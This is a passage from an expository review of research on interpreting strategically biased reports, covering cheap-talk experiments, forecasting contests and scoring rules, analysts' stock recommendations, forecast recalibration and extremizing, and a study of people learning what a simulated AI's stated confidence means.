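Strategy feedback had little effect. Full investment rose from 28% to 35%, but Wilson and Vespa found that the increase was not statistically significant. After "invest", the chance of a good investment was below two thirds in both treatments, so partial investment was usually the right response, and it was also the most common one. Evaluators were already discounting the message sensibly on average, so the small change doesn't mean they misunderstood what they saw. Feedback alone didn't make reporters reliable enough to justify full investment.

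Chat changed the rules reporters followed. About three quarters of the conversations mentioned the same arrangement, in which the reporter tells the truth and the evaluator still invests partially when she says "don't". He gives up some profit on bad investments, and in return she has less reason to hide them. Evaluators largely kept to this, choosing partial investment after 73% of "don't" messages. Seeing a reporter's rule is useful for deciding whether to trust her, but in this game an agreement that rewarded bad news did far more to change the rule.

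### Seeing the rule before the message

A harder test of the evaluator's reasoning is to show him the reporter's rule in advance and make her stick to it. Lizzeri and colleagues did this in an experiment published in *Econometrica* in 2022. A computer draws a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The evaluator earns $2 if he guesses its colour, and the reporter earns $2 if he guesses red. Before the draw, she chooses how often to send each message for each colour, and he sees these probabilities. Under full commitment, she cannot depart from them, so he needs only Bayes' rule to work out how likely the ball is to be red.

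Suppose she always calls a red ball red and calls a blue ball red half the time. Since there are twice as many blue balls as red ones, a "red" message is right 50% of the time. Theory predicts this rule because it is the least honest one that can still persuade a perfect evaluator to guess red.

Real evaluators responded in the right direction but imprecisely. In the simplest version, with only two possible messages, they guessed red 57% of the time when the rule and the message made red more likely, and 11% of the time when blue was more likely. A perfect evaluator would have guessed red 100% of the time in the first case and 0% in the second.

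Evaluators also read the messages too literally. A reporter can choose a rule under which the message "blue" means the ball is probably red. When the message, read according to the rule, meant that red was more likely, evaluators guessed red 62% of the time if the message was "red" but only 38% if it was "blue". Even when the ball was almost certainly red, some guessed blue.

Individual evaluators were more consistent than these averages suggest. Lizzeri and colleagues looked for the cutoff that best fitted each evaluator's guesses, such as guessing red whenever its probability is above 60%. For 89% of evaluators, a cutoff accounted for more than four fifths of the guesses. About a quarter had cutoffs within five percentage points of those a perfect evaluator would have shown in the same situations. Some of the rest demanded too much evidence, and others too little.

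Because of these errors, the correlation between the truth and the guess was 0.22 in the full-commitment treatment with three possible messages, while a perfect evaluator would have achieved 0.34 with the same messages. Evaluators lost about a third of the available correlation although they could see the full strategy. The figures come from the last ten of 25 rounds, after plenty of practice with full feedback. Some of the errors in other experiments may therefore have the same cause, since an evaluator who has worked out a reporting strategy can still fail to draw the right conclusion from it.

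Many evaluators hesitated when a "red" message was only 50% reliable. Lizzeri and colleagues estimate that, because of this imprecision, a reporter would have earned more by being somewhat more honest and calling blue balls red less than half the time. Full honesty would still have earned her less than a mixture of truth and lies.

In another treatment, the announced rule produced the message only 20% of the time, and the rest of the time the reporter could secretly revise her answer after seeing the ball. Evaluators sensibly paid little attention to the announced rule. But every evaluator whose cutoff differed from a perfect evaluator's was too easily persuaded, whereas with full commitment some were too sceptical.

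### When evaluators discount inflated promises

People can adjust well to exaggeration in a familiar setting. In *Communication in context*, Casella, Kartik and colleagues studied promises, where only the reporter knows what she intends. She has $10 to divide with the evaluator if he agrees to play. If he declines, each of them gets $2. Before he decides, she makes him a nonbinding offer. In the competitive version, two reporters make private offers and he can play with only one of them.

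Competition inflated the average offer from $4.90 with one reporter to $5.90 with two, over all laboratory rounds. The amounts that reporters actually gave barely changed, and neither did the amounts that evaluators expected to receive, which they had a financial reason to state accurately. Evaluators did not take the higher offers at face value, but they were no less willing to play.

The meaning of a $6 offer changed most. Such offers were rare without competition, and more than half of the reporters who made them gave nothing. They were common under competition, when fewer than a fifth of the reporters who made them gave nothing. Casella and colleagues found that evaluators in the laboratory expected about the same from a $6 offer under competition as from a $5 offer without it, most often $5 in both cases.

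The evaluators did this without learning from outcomes, since they never found out what a reporter had given in any of the eight rounds. But they switched roles at random between rounds, so many had made inflated offers themselves. That may have taught them what such offers meant, just as having hidden a low number may help a person interpret someone else's silence.

Evaluators adjusted their expectations less completely for individual messages. Reporters who offered $6 gave considerably more under competition than without it, but evaluators' average expectations after a $6 offer were only slightly higher, by an amount that could be chance. In an online version of the experiment, 44% of evaluators who heard a $6 offer under competition expected the full $6. Evaluators were rightly unpersuaded by $7 offers, which were fairly common in the competitive laboratory sessions and usually came from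 reporters who gave relatively little.

Earlier experiments on cheap talk found more credulity. Cai and Wang's *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2006) varied how far the two sides' interests agreed. Lizzeri and colleagues say that reporters in that study revealed more than equilibrium theory predicts and that evaluators trusted them too much. They describe a similar result from a 1999 experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, in which letting sellers talk led to trades that theory rules out, partly because buyers were too credulous.

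Two things make these findings easier to reconcile. First, if reporters are more honest than theory predicts, an evaluator who trusts them more than equilibrium theory recommends can look gullible and still be roughly right about them. Second, the settings differ in how familiar they are. Most people have heard rivals outbid each other with promises, but few have had to work out how much a stranger will exaggerate in an abstract game. The second explanation is plausible but untested, since no experiment here gave the same people both tasks.

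### Checking one of two claims

Evaluators can often verify part of a report, as when an employer tests one of the skills on a job application. In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) gave each reporter two cards with values from 1 to 9. A hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11, which happens 44% of the time. The reporter made a claim about both cards, and the evaluator saw one of them before accepting or rejecting the hand. The reporter earned a point if the evaluator accepted, and the evaluator earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one.

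In one treatment the reporter decided which card to show, and in the other the evaluator decided which to check. The 192 participants played 30 periods with changing partners. After each period both players saw the two cards, the claim and the result.

Reporters told the truth about both cards in fewer than 20% of bad hands. If a bad hand contained a 7 or higher, they usually reported that card truthfully and inflated the other. Evaluators did much better than they would have by ignoring the reports and always rejecting, but not as well as they could have by responding optimally to the reporters they met.

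| Share of correct decisions | Reporter chooses the card | Evaluator chooses the card |
|---|---|---|
| Always reject | 56% | 56% |
| Actual evaluators | 77% | 78% |
| A simple rule | 82% | 85% |
| Best response to the actual reporters | 83% | 85% |

The simple rule is to accept only if the reporter claims a good hand and the visible card is at least 7. An evaluator who chooses which card to see should also check the higher claim and reject if it is false. Actual evaluators achieved about three quarters of the possible improvement over always rejecting.

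When the reporter chose which card to show, she showed the higher one 96% of the time, so the card was weaker evidence of a good hand than a randomly chosen card of the same value. A randomly chosen 6 belongs to a good hand 56% of the time, because any 5 or higher completes it. If the 6 is the higher card, only a 5 or another 6 can complete the hand, and the chance of a good hand falls to 27%. When the reporter claimed a good hand in this treatment, evaluators accepted a 6 more than 40% of the time, though rejecting it would have paid better. They did partly allow for the selection, since for visible cards from 3 to 7 they accepted significantly less often when the reporter had chosen the card than when they had chosen it themselves.

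Evaluators who could choose which claim to check often chose badly. They checked the higher claim only 65% of the time, and none of them always checked it, although it was more likely to be a lie. For example, reporters claimed a 7 and a 4 on 129 occasions, but the hand was good on only 38 of them. An evaluator who checked the 7 and accepted the hand if the 7 was real would have been right 80% of the time, compared with 53% for one who did the same with the 4.

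They handled a discovered lie much better. When a check exposed a false claim, they rejected the hand 95% of the time, and only about 10% of those hands were good. They didn't need a theory of the reporter's strategy to see that a claim about a visible card was false, but they did need one to decide which claim to check or to work out what a true claim implied about the other card.

Practice made little difference. Acceptance rates fell slightly during the first five periods, and Burdea and colleagues found no trend after that, even though evaluators saw both cards after every decision. Choosing which card to check didn't measurably help evaluators either, since the gap between 77% and 78% could easily be chance. Evaluators wasted about a third of their checks on the lower claim, while reporters who had the choice nearly always showed the more informative card.

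## Forecasters, financial analysts and statistical correction

Evaluators in laboratories rarely see more than a few dozen reports. Economists, stock analysts and entrants in forecasting tournaments leave much longer records, so people who use their forecasts have a better chance of learning how to interpret them. Users can also rely on a formula that compares past forecasts with outcomes, instead of on their own judgment. In both cases, they have to allow for forecasters who shape their reports to suit how people grade them.

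### Paying for honest probabilities

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and its outcome into points. The rule is *proper* if a forecaster can never expect more points than she gets by stating her true belief. Meteorologists developed such rules in the 1950s, as Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) recount in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. A common one is

score = 1 − (forecast − outcome)²

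where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This is 1 minus the Brier score described earlier.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 70%. If she says so, she can expect 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79 points. If she says 90%, she can expect 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.75. Misstating a belief by d loses her d² points on average, as under the payment rule for evaluators in the nested-balls game. A rule that simply subtracted the size of the error from 1 would not be proper, though it would look just as reasonable. Under that rule, she could expect 0.58 points for saying 70% and 0.70 for saying 100%, so she would claim to be certain of rain.

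However, the penalty for a small distortion is tiny. Shifting a forecast by five percentage points worsens the score by 0.0025 points. A proper scoring rule therefore works best when the forecaster cares about her score and little else.

### Prizes for first place

Witkowski and colleagues note that, outside experiments, organisers seldom pay forecasters according to their scores. Most run competitions, in which only the highest-ranked entrants win anything. The Good Judgment Project, a tournament on geopolitical questions, named its top 2% "superforecasters" and paid for them to attend a conference.

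Ranking forecasters changes their incentives even if the organisers score them with a proper rule. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has an 80% chance and expects her only rival to say 90%. If she says 80%, she wins only if the event fails to happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95%, she wins whenever it happens, so her chance of winning rises to 80%. The exaggeration lowers her expected score by only about 0.02 points.

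Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care about both their score and their rank. In their model, such forecasters typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0% or 100%. A well-calibrated forecaster can therefore look overconfident, but a user who adjusts correctly for the exaggeration can still be well calibrated.

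Some competitors do this deliberately. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, to predict American college basketball games. He modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, compare contests with the reputational motive described earlier. Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, and a forecaster has a private signal that points to 4%. If the signal and the shared expectation are equally precise, her honest forecast is 3%, halfway between them.

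In a contest with very many entrants, she also has to think about how many others will be right. Fewer people will have predicted an unusual outcome, so she gains by moving away from the 2% that everyone started with. In this example, the equilibrium weight on her signal is about 62% instead of 50%, so she forecasts 3.2%.

A forecaster who wants to look well informed is tempted in the other direction. If the market takes every forecast as honest, it will infer her signal from her forecast, and she wants that signal to look accurate. Her best guess about growth is 3%, so she forecasts 2.5%, as an honest forecaster with a 3% signal would. This trick fails once the market expects it, and in equilibrium her forecasts become vaguer but not biased.

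A user who reads "3%" should therefore draw different conclusions depending on the forecaster's motive.

| What the forecaster is doing | Weight on her signal | Best estimate of growth after "3%" |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting honestly | 50% | 3.0% |
| Competing in a large contest | 62% | 2.8% |
| Shading for a market that trusts her | 25% | 4.0% |

A long record can help separate these cases. Honest forecasts are uncorrelated with their errors, whereas in a contest high forecasts tend to be too high and low ones too low. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite two studies of real forecasters that found the contest pattern. Jiang and Chen, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, also found that stock analysts put too much weight on their private information when they forecast company earnings. Overconfidence could also explain this, but the analysts did it more when they had more to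 gain or less to lose from it, which suggests that incentives are the larger cause.

#### Replacing the ranking with a lottery

Witkowski and colleagues proved that a forecasting competition that picks its winner without using chance cannot always make honesty strictly the best choice. A forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, but the contest has only finitely many possible results, so some changes to her forecast will not affect who wins.

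Their solution is a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning. With two forecasters, each one's chance of the prize is 50% plus half the difference between her score and her rival's. The forecaster who believes the probability is 80% and faces a rival who reports 90% now has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports honestly and a 49.4% chance if she reports 95%.

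The lottery rewards honesty, but holding it on a single question is a poor way to find the better forecaster. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose holding a lottery on each of many independent questions and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of questions grows, the chance of picking the best forecaster approaches 100%, though sometimes very slowly. If the true probability is always 80%, and one forecaster says 80% while the other says 90%, the better one needs about 27,000 questions for a 95% chance of winning more lotteries. Comparing their total scores would take only about 170 questions if both forecasters stayed honest.

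### How investors read stock recommendations

Stock analysts have a simpler reason to slant their reports. An analyst who works for a brokerage tells clients whether to buy, hold or sell a company's shares. A "buy" recommendation brings in more commissions than a "sell", because any client can act on it, while usually only clients who already own the shares will act on a "sell". Favorable reports also keep the company's managers willing to talk to her. The pressure is stronger if her firm is the company's *underwriter*, which manages the sale of its new shares or bonds. Researchers call such analysts "affiliated".

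*Are small investors naive about incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) examines whether investors allow for analysts' incentives. The details here come from the 2004 working paper, *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, which covers American companies between 1993 and 2002. Only about 5% of the recommendations were "sell" or "strong sell". On a scale from 1 ("strong sell") to 5 ("strong buy"), recommendations from affiliated analysts averaged about 4.0, and those from other analysts averaged 3.76.

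Malmendier and Shanthikumar measured investors' responses using trades on the New York Stock Exchange on the day of a recommendation and the next trading day. They treated trades below $20,000 as those of individuals and trades above $50,000 as those of institutions, and left out those in between. For each group, they compared the numbers of buyer-initiated and seller-initiated trades, relative to the group's usual balance for that company in that year. The table shows the reactions to unaffiliated analysts.

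| Recommendation | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought, about twice as strongly |
| Buy | No significant reaction | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No significant reaction |
| Sell or strong sell | Sold | Sold |

Large traders treated each recommendation as one step lower than stated, while small traders followed it literally. Large traders also reacted less to a "buy" or "strong buy" from an affiliated analyst, but small traders did not distinguish between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts.

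Over the year after a recommendation, a portfolio that literally followed unaffiliated analysts' advice trailed the market by 4.5%, and one that literally followed affiliated analysts' advice trailed it by 17.8%. Heavier net buying by small traders also tended to precede lower returns.

Small investors may not know which analysts are affiliated, since finding out takes effort. But that would not explain why they ignore the general bias, which is visible in the scarcity of "sell" recommendations. A rational investor who could not tell affiliated analysts from unaffiliated ones would discount every recommendation a little. Malmendier and Shanthikumar also looked at brokerages that never underwrite anything, whose independence is easy to check. These firms gave the least inflated recommendations, yet small traders showed no unusual reaction to them.

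Trade size is an imperfect guide to who is trading, because an institution can split a large order into small ones. That would make the two groups look more alike, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between them. More seriously, the comparison doesn't show how large traders came to discount analysts' recommendations. Malmendier and Shanthikumar mention that professionals specialise, get more frequent feedback and lose clients if they invest badly. Finance also attracts people who are already better at such decisions. Only some of these explanations involve learning from analysts' records.

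The trades also don't show what large investors believed about the analysts' rules. These investors may have applied the extra discount to affiliated analysts because they considered the analysts' motives, or just because they noticed that those analysts' recommendations had done worse.

A recommendation can be too positive because the analyst sincerely admires the company or because she wants to please someone. In *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009) later separated these explanations by comparing an analyst's recommendation with her earnings forecast for the same company. Sincere optimism should inflate both, whereas an analyst who wants to attract small investors has more reason to inflate the recommendation than the forecast. An outside evaluator can use the same comparison whenever a reporter sends two messages that draw on the same information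 but serve different purposes.

### Learning which analysts are accurate

Investors as a group seem to learn from an analyst's record, at least about her accuracy. In *Investor learning about analyst predictive ability*, Chen, Francis and Jiang (2005) followed new analysts from their first recorded forecasts, collecting 73,187 forecasts of quarterly earnings for 1,969 companies between 1990 and mid-2000. For each forecast, they measured how far the share price moved over two days in response to the difference between that forecast and the average of the others.

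In their model, investors start with a general opinion of a new analyst and gradually replace it with her record. After they have seen N of her errors, the weight on her record is

w = kN / (1 + kN)

A k of about 0.1 fitted share prices best. The record therefore gets half the weight after 10 errors, three quarters after 30, and nine tenths after 90. The median analyst in the sample had a record of 13 errors.

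An example from Chen and colleagues shows why the length of the record matters. Investors initially expect any new analyst to have an average error of 0.10. Analyst A has averaged 0.01 over 500 forecasts, B has averaged 0.01 over two, and C has averaged 0.04 over 100. Someone looking only at the averages would trust A and B equally. With k at 0.1, a careful learner would expect errors of about 0.01 from A, 0.09 from B and 0.05 from C, and so would trust C more than B.

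Share prices fitted the careful version better. When Chen and colleagues put both versions into one regression, removing the term that combined accuracy with the length of the record made the fit significantly worse, but removing the term for accuracy alone did not.

This is good evidence that investors take the length of a record into account, but it doesn't show that they learn at the right speed. Chen and colleagues estimated k from investors' reactions and did not compare it with an ideal value. They also acknowledge that investors who keep their first impressions too long would produce a similar pattern. The model explained less than 0.5% of the variation in price movements, so it is little help in predicting the response to any one forecast.

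The study is also about competence rather than honesty. It measures each forecast against the average of the others, which removes any bias that all analysts share. If every analyst exaggerated by the same amount, the results would look the same whether or not investors noticed.

### Steady bias and erratic error

A predictable bias ought to do less harm than random error, because a user can subtract it. Hilary and Hsu (2013), in *Analyst Forecast Consistency*, give the example of an analyst whose forecasts are always three cents too low. A second analyst is two cents too high half the time and two cents too low the other half. The second analyst's errors are smaller and average zero, but the first analyst's forecasts are more useful, because a user who adds three cents to them will know the company's earnings exactly.

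Hilary and Hsu tested whether investors see it this way, using quarterly forecasts from 1994 to 2006 for 38,096 analyst-company pairs. They ranked the analysts covering each company on accuracy, based on the average size of their errors, and separately on consistency, based on how much their errors varied. They then measured how strongly share prices responded when each analyst changed her forecast.

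Moving from the bottom to the top of the consistency ranking raised the price response by 8.7 units, compared with 2.0 for accuracy. The median response was 5.8, so the effect of consistency is large. The fourfold gap is less certain, because the effect of consistency was only about 1.6 times that of accuracy when Hilary and Hsu used a second measure that reduces the influence of extreme values.

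They also split the sample by how much of each company institutions owned. These results use the second measure.

| Effect on the price response | Low institutional ownership | High institutional ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.40 | 1.03 |
| Accuracy | 0.53 | 0.37 |

Consistency mattered much more where institutions owned more of the shares. The effect of accuracy also differed with institutional ownership, but that difference could be chance. The consistency result agrees with the evidence from stock recommendations that professional investors correct for a predictable bias better than individuals do. Hilary, Hsu and Wang (2014), in *Management Forecast Consistency*, found much the same for forecasts by companies' own managers. Consistent managers had more influence, and sophisticated investors understood the value of consistency better.

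One objection is that consistent analysts may just have better sources inside the company, so investors would trust them whatever their record. Hilary and Hsu tested this by comparing the market's response to analysts' first six forecasts with the same analysts' consistency over the next six. If investors had recognised well-connected analysts from the start, they should have responded more strongly at first to those who later proved consistent, but Hilary and Hsu found no significant relationship. The result fits the idea that investors need time to learn, although an estimate from only six forecasts is noisy and could miss a modest effect.

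Analysts appear to take advantage of investors' ability to correct their forecasts. Managers like to beat forecasts and may give better information to analysts who set low targets. Hilary and Hsu found that analysts who more often forecast too low had more consistent errors but were less accurate. Such analysts were more common among those covering companies with many institutional shareholders. Here, the reporter does respond to the evaluator's discount, but the response can leave the evaluator better informed, because investors can subtract the bias and still benefit from the analyst's improved access to information.

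### Correcting forecasts by formula

An investor who adds three cents to an analyst's forecast is using a very simple correction formula. Probabilities need a slightly different one, because adding ten points to a forecast of 95% would give an impossible answer. The usual method works with *odds*, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1. *Log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds, and the correction is

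corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds

The intercept, a, corrects forecasts that are consistently too high or too low. The slope, b, corrects forecasts that are too extreme or too cautious. The formula raises the stated odds to the power b and then multiplies them by eᵃ. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, it takes the square root of the odds, so 9 to 1 (90%) becomes 3 to 1 (75%).

| Stated probability | Too extreme (a = 0, b = 0.5) | Too cautious (a = 0, b = 2) | Odds twice too high (a = −0.69, b = 1) |
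|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 69% | 43% |
| 75% | 63% | 90% | 60% |
| 90% | 75% | 99% | 82% |
| 99% | 91% | 99.99% | 98% |

To find a and b, a user collects old forecasts with known outcomes and picks the values that would have given the best scores. According to *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022), this is a widely used way to correct distortions in individual forecasts.

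Recalibration is a form of decoding, so the same slope of 0.5 may correct both a forecaster who sincerely overrates her knowledge and one who exaggerates to win a prize. It cannot restore information that a forecaster has left out. The financial platform described earlier gives vague forecasts that are already calibrated, so the best correction would leave them unchanged. It would also leave unchanged the forecasts of an ignorant forecaster who has learned to pass a calibration test.

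Turner, Steyvers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, measured the gain from correcting forecasts when many people forecast the same events. They used forecasts that volunteers had submitted to a website. One of their best methods corrected each person's forecasts, then averaged the log-odds. The correction varied from person to person, but the method used everyone's data to make the estimates more stable. Compared with a simple average of the original forecasts, this method improved the mean Brier score by 28.2% and did better on 85% of the individual problems. A 28.2% improvement would lower a Brier score of 0.20 to about 0.14.

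Allowing for differences between people helped little. A version that applied the same correction to everyone had only a slightly worse Brier score and beat the simple average on slightly more problems. Most of the benefit apparently came from correcting distortions the forecasters shared, which a user can estimate without a long record for each person.

### Weighting forecasters by their records

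A user can also give more weight to forecasters who have done well. Suppose two analysts predict a company's profits. Neither is biased, and their errors are unrelated, but the average squared error is 1 for the first and 4 for the second. A plain average of their forecasts has an average squared error of 1.25, which is higher than the first analyst's alone. Giving the first a weight of 80% and the second 20% reduces it to 0.8, which is lower than either analyst's alone.

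These weights are only as accurate as the records they are based on. If 100 equally skilled forecasters each answer 20 yes-or-no questions, with a 70% chance of getting each one right, three or four of them will typically get at least 18 right. A user who took those results at face value would conclude that these forecasters are right at least 90% of the time and give them far too much weight.

The remedy is to weight forecasters equally at first and gradually shift towards weighting them by their track records, which resembles how investors seem to treat new analysts. How fast to shift depends on how much forecasters really differ in skill. If luck explains nearly all the differences in their scores, equal weights are hard to beat.

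Prizes for first place make the problem worse. A forecaster who exaggerates to win will sometimes finish first because her gamble paid off. A user who then gives her forecasts extra weight rewards the distortion he wants to remove.

### Pushing the average away from the middle

Even when every forecaster is honest and calibrated, the average of their forecasts is often too cautious. The usual correction, called *extremizing*, pushes the average closer to 0% or 100%. In the log-odds formula, this means a slope above 1.

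*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron and colleagues, 2014) explains why it helps to move an averaged forecast closer to 0% or 100%. One reason is that probabilities can't go past those limits. Suppose the correct probability is 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, and three people estimate it. One gets it right, one overstates the odds by a factor of five, and one understates them by the same factor. Their forecasts are 95%, 99% and 79%, which average 91%. The average is too low because the two errors, though equal in odds, are unequal in percentage points: the high forecast has little room to rise and is off by only 4 points, while the low one is off by 16. Taking the median or averaging the log-odds avoids this problem and gives 95%.

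The other reason is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence and so gives a less extreme probability. Suppose an event starts at 50%, and two people each have a separate clue that raises it to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Their average is 80%, but someone with both clues would multiply the odds and get 16 to 1, or 94%. A slope of 2 makes that correction. But if both people had read the same newspaper article, they would share one clue, and 80% would be right. The best slope therefore depends on how much of their information the forecasters share, which a user usually cannot see.

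Gaming can even make a simple average of forecasts more accurate. The economists in the earlier example expect 2% growth and have private signals about the true figure. If growth turns out to be 4%, a large group of honest forecasters will average 3%, because each gives half the weight to the shared starting point of 2%. Contestants who give their signals a weight of 62% will average 3.2%, which is closer. Witkowski and colleagues mention a 2013 paper by Lichtendahl and co-authors that proves a result of this kind.

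That is a weak argument for contests. According to Witkowski and colleagues, the best aggregation methods consistently beat simple averaging in practice and can use honest reports. They name two such methods, an extremized mean and a log-odds method that Satopää and co-authors published in 2014.

#### Which way to push

A rule that always pushes forecasts away from 50% can move them in the wrong direction. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* argues that the right reference point is the *base rate*, or how often events of that kind happen. Suppose the base rate is 10% and the average forecast is 30%. The forecasters apparently have evidence that the event is more likely than usual. Doubling the log-odds would push the forecast away from 50%, down to 16%, while doubling its distance from the base rate in log-odds would raise it to 62%.

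Sometimes the correction should make the average forecast less extreme. On several public data sets, the method in *Extremizing and Antiextremizing* moved the average back towards the base rate in 18% to 73% of cases. This happened much more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate. Always extremizing would have moved many of those averages the wrong way.

*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* draws on a 2021 paper by Neyman and Roughgarden, which offers a way to choose the slope without fitting it to past data. The post tentatively recommends extremizing the average log-odds by default. More tentatively, it suggests using a historical base rate only where that rate has been fairly stable, as its author believes it has been for yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. The default recommendation depends on an assumption about how forecasters'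 information overlaps.

### When correction fails

Correcting forecasts by a formula requires known outcomes, and a short record can be very misleading. Suppose a user has ten forecasts of 90% from one person. A perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 35% chance of being right about all ten, which would imply an infinite slope. She also has a 7% chance of being right about seven or fewer. Seven would imply a slope of about 0.39, which would wrongly turn her next 90% into 70%. By the earlier formula for telling two rates apart, a user would need about 40 such forecasts to distinguish, with a 10% risk of error, someone who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 75% of the time. Pooling data from many forecasters helps if they tend to make the same mistakes.

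If the user combines forecasts without checking them against outcomes, averaging reduces errors that differ between forecasters but not an error they all share, and extremizing can make the shared error bigger. If 20 forecasters all say 80% because they trust the same faulty poll, and the evidence supports only 60%, extremizing with a slope of 2 will produce 94%. Adding more forecasters who rely on that poll won't help. With enough resolved questions, the user can estimate a shared bias and remove it, but only if the next questions resemble the old ones.

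Competition doesn't necessarily remove a shared bias either. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that affiliated analysts' recommendations were more inflated for companies that more analysts covered. A user who treated wide coverage as a safeguard would have been least cautious about these recommendations where they were most inflated.

Forecasters may also learn the formula. Suppose a user applies a slope of 0.5, and a forecaster who believes 90% wants him to end up at 90%. She can say 98.8%, which is odds of 81 to 1, because the correction takes the square root of the odds and gives 9 to 1, or 90%. If a proper rule scores her original statement, this exaggeration worsens her expected score by less than 0.01 points, so even a modest interest in the user's decision could outweigh it. If the rule scores the corrected forecast instead, she has good reason to exaggerate, because the corrected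 forecast will then match her true belief. As with the adapting seller described earlier, the main danger comes before the user's record reflects the change.

This is hard to detect from tournament scores, because they measure the accuracy of the corrected forecasts, not whether anyone understood the forecasters' strategy. Changing the incentives would be a better test. In the growth example, a user who has learned from contest forecasts will move each one about a fifth of the way toward 2%. If the organisers then drop the prize and pay everyone by a proper rule, an honest forecaster will say 3%, and the user's old formula will turn that into 2.8%. A user who knew why the contest forecasts were too extreme could stop correcting forecasts once the prize was gone.

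## Learning to read an AI system's stated confidence

Many AI systems attach a confidence to their answers, either as a number ("80%") or a phrase ("very likely"). The stated confidence is often too high or too low. If the distortion stays the same, an overseer can still use it, because he can learn from outcomes how often answers at each stated confidence are right. Learning this would not be enough if the system changed its reports in response to his grades, but the systems in these studies did not adapt to their users.

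### Fifty judgements with immediate feedback

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this kind of decoding with 200 people online. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with its confidence rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the answer was correct and immediately learned whether they were right, earning a cent for each correct judgement. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence figures meant.

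Li and Steyvers simulated the AI and made half of its answers wrong. They drew its confidence from one distribution when it was right and from another when it was wrong. They randomly assigned each person to one of four versions. The typical figures and best rules in this table follow from those distributions.

| AI | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Best rule: accept answers at | People's accuracy, trials 1–10 | People's accuracy, trials 41–50 |
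|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 60% or more | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 80% or more | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 30% or more | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 40% or less | 42% | 69% |

People who had the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten. In the last ten they also accepted 92% of its right answers, so they learned to be sceptical of high stated confidence without rejecting everything.

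Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. People started below chance because they trusted high confidence, and 44% never learned, meaning they were right in at most 60% of the last 20 trials. In each of the other groups, fewer than 15% failed to learn. This cutoff is rough, since a person with a true accuracy of 70% has a 23% chance of scoring 12 or fewer out of 20. But Li and Steyvers used it for every group, so its roughness can't explain such a large difference.

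The reversed figures contain the same amount of information as the standard ones, because swapping "accept" and "reject" turns one problem into the other. The 17-point gap in final accuracy therefore comes from what people expected confidence to mean.

### A rule for learning from each answer

Li and Steyvers describe the learner's beliefs with the log-odds formula given earlier for correcting forecasts. The intercept is the learner's *trust*, or general inclination to believe the AI. The slope is the learner's *sensitivity*, or how strongly their belief rises with the AI's stated confidence. Sensitivity is negative if the learner thinks the AI is more likely to be wrong when it states high confidence.

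After each trial, the learner compares the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with his belief. The difference is his surprise, and it changes both quantities:

new trust = old trust + trust rate × surprise

new sensitivity = old sensitivity + sensitivity rate × surprise × log-odds of the stated confidence

This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists first proposed to explain conditioning in animals. Li and Steyvers let the rates differ between right and wrong answers.

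Suppose a learner with the overconfident AI has the group's average starting trust, 0.62, and a sensitivity of 0.55. The AI states 80%, or log-odds of 1.39. His own log-odds are 0.62 + 0.55 × 1.39 = 1.38, so he also puts the chance that the answer is right at 80%. The answer is wrong, and his surprise is −0.80. After wrong answers, this group's estimated rates were 0.46 for trust and 0.05 for sensitivity. His trust therefore drops to 0.25 and his sensitivity to 0.49, and the next time the AI states 80%, he will put the chance at 72%. If the answer had been right, the group's other rates (0.29 for trust and 0.55 for sensitivity) would have raised his belief to 84%, mostly by increasing his sensitivity.

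By the last trial, average trust in this group had fallen to −1.9 and sensitivity had risen to about 2.8. A learner with the starting values is more likely to accept than reject any answer above about 24% confidence. With the final values, that threshold is about 66%, still a little below the ideal of 73%.

In the reversed group, learning requires sensitivity to fall below zero. It reached an average of −2.15 among learners but ended at 0.01 among non-learners. The typical non-learner had apparently stopped trusting high confidence but had not started to distrust it, and so ignored a nearly perfect clue. Non-learners also had much lower sensitivity rates, 0.04 after right answers and 0.015 after wrong ones, compared with 0.14 and 0.50 for learners. These rates describe the failure more than they explain it, because Li and Steyvers estimated them from the same judgements they used to label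 people as non-learners.

The model also can't fully separate beliefs from choices. People only answered "correct" or "wrong", and in the model, someone who believes "correct" is 80% likely chooses it 80% of the time. A person who always picked the likelier option would look far more sensitive than he is.

### What made the task easy

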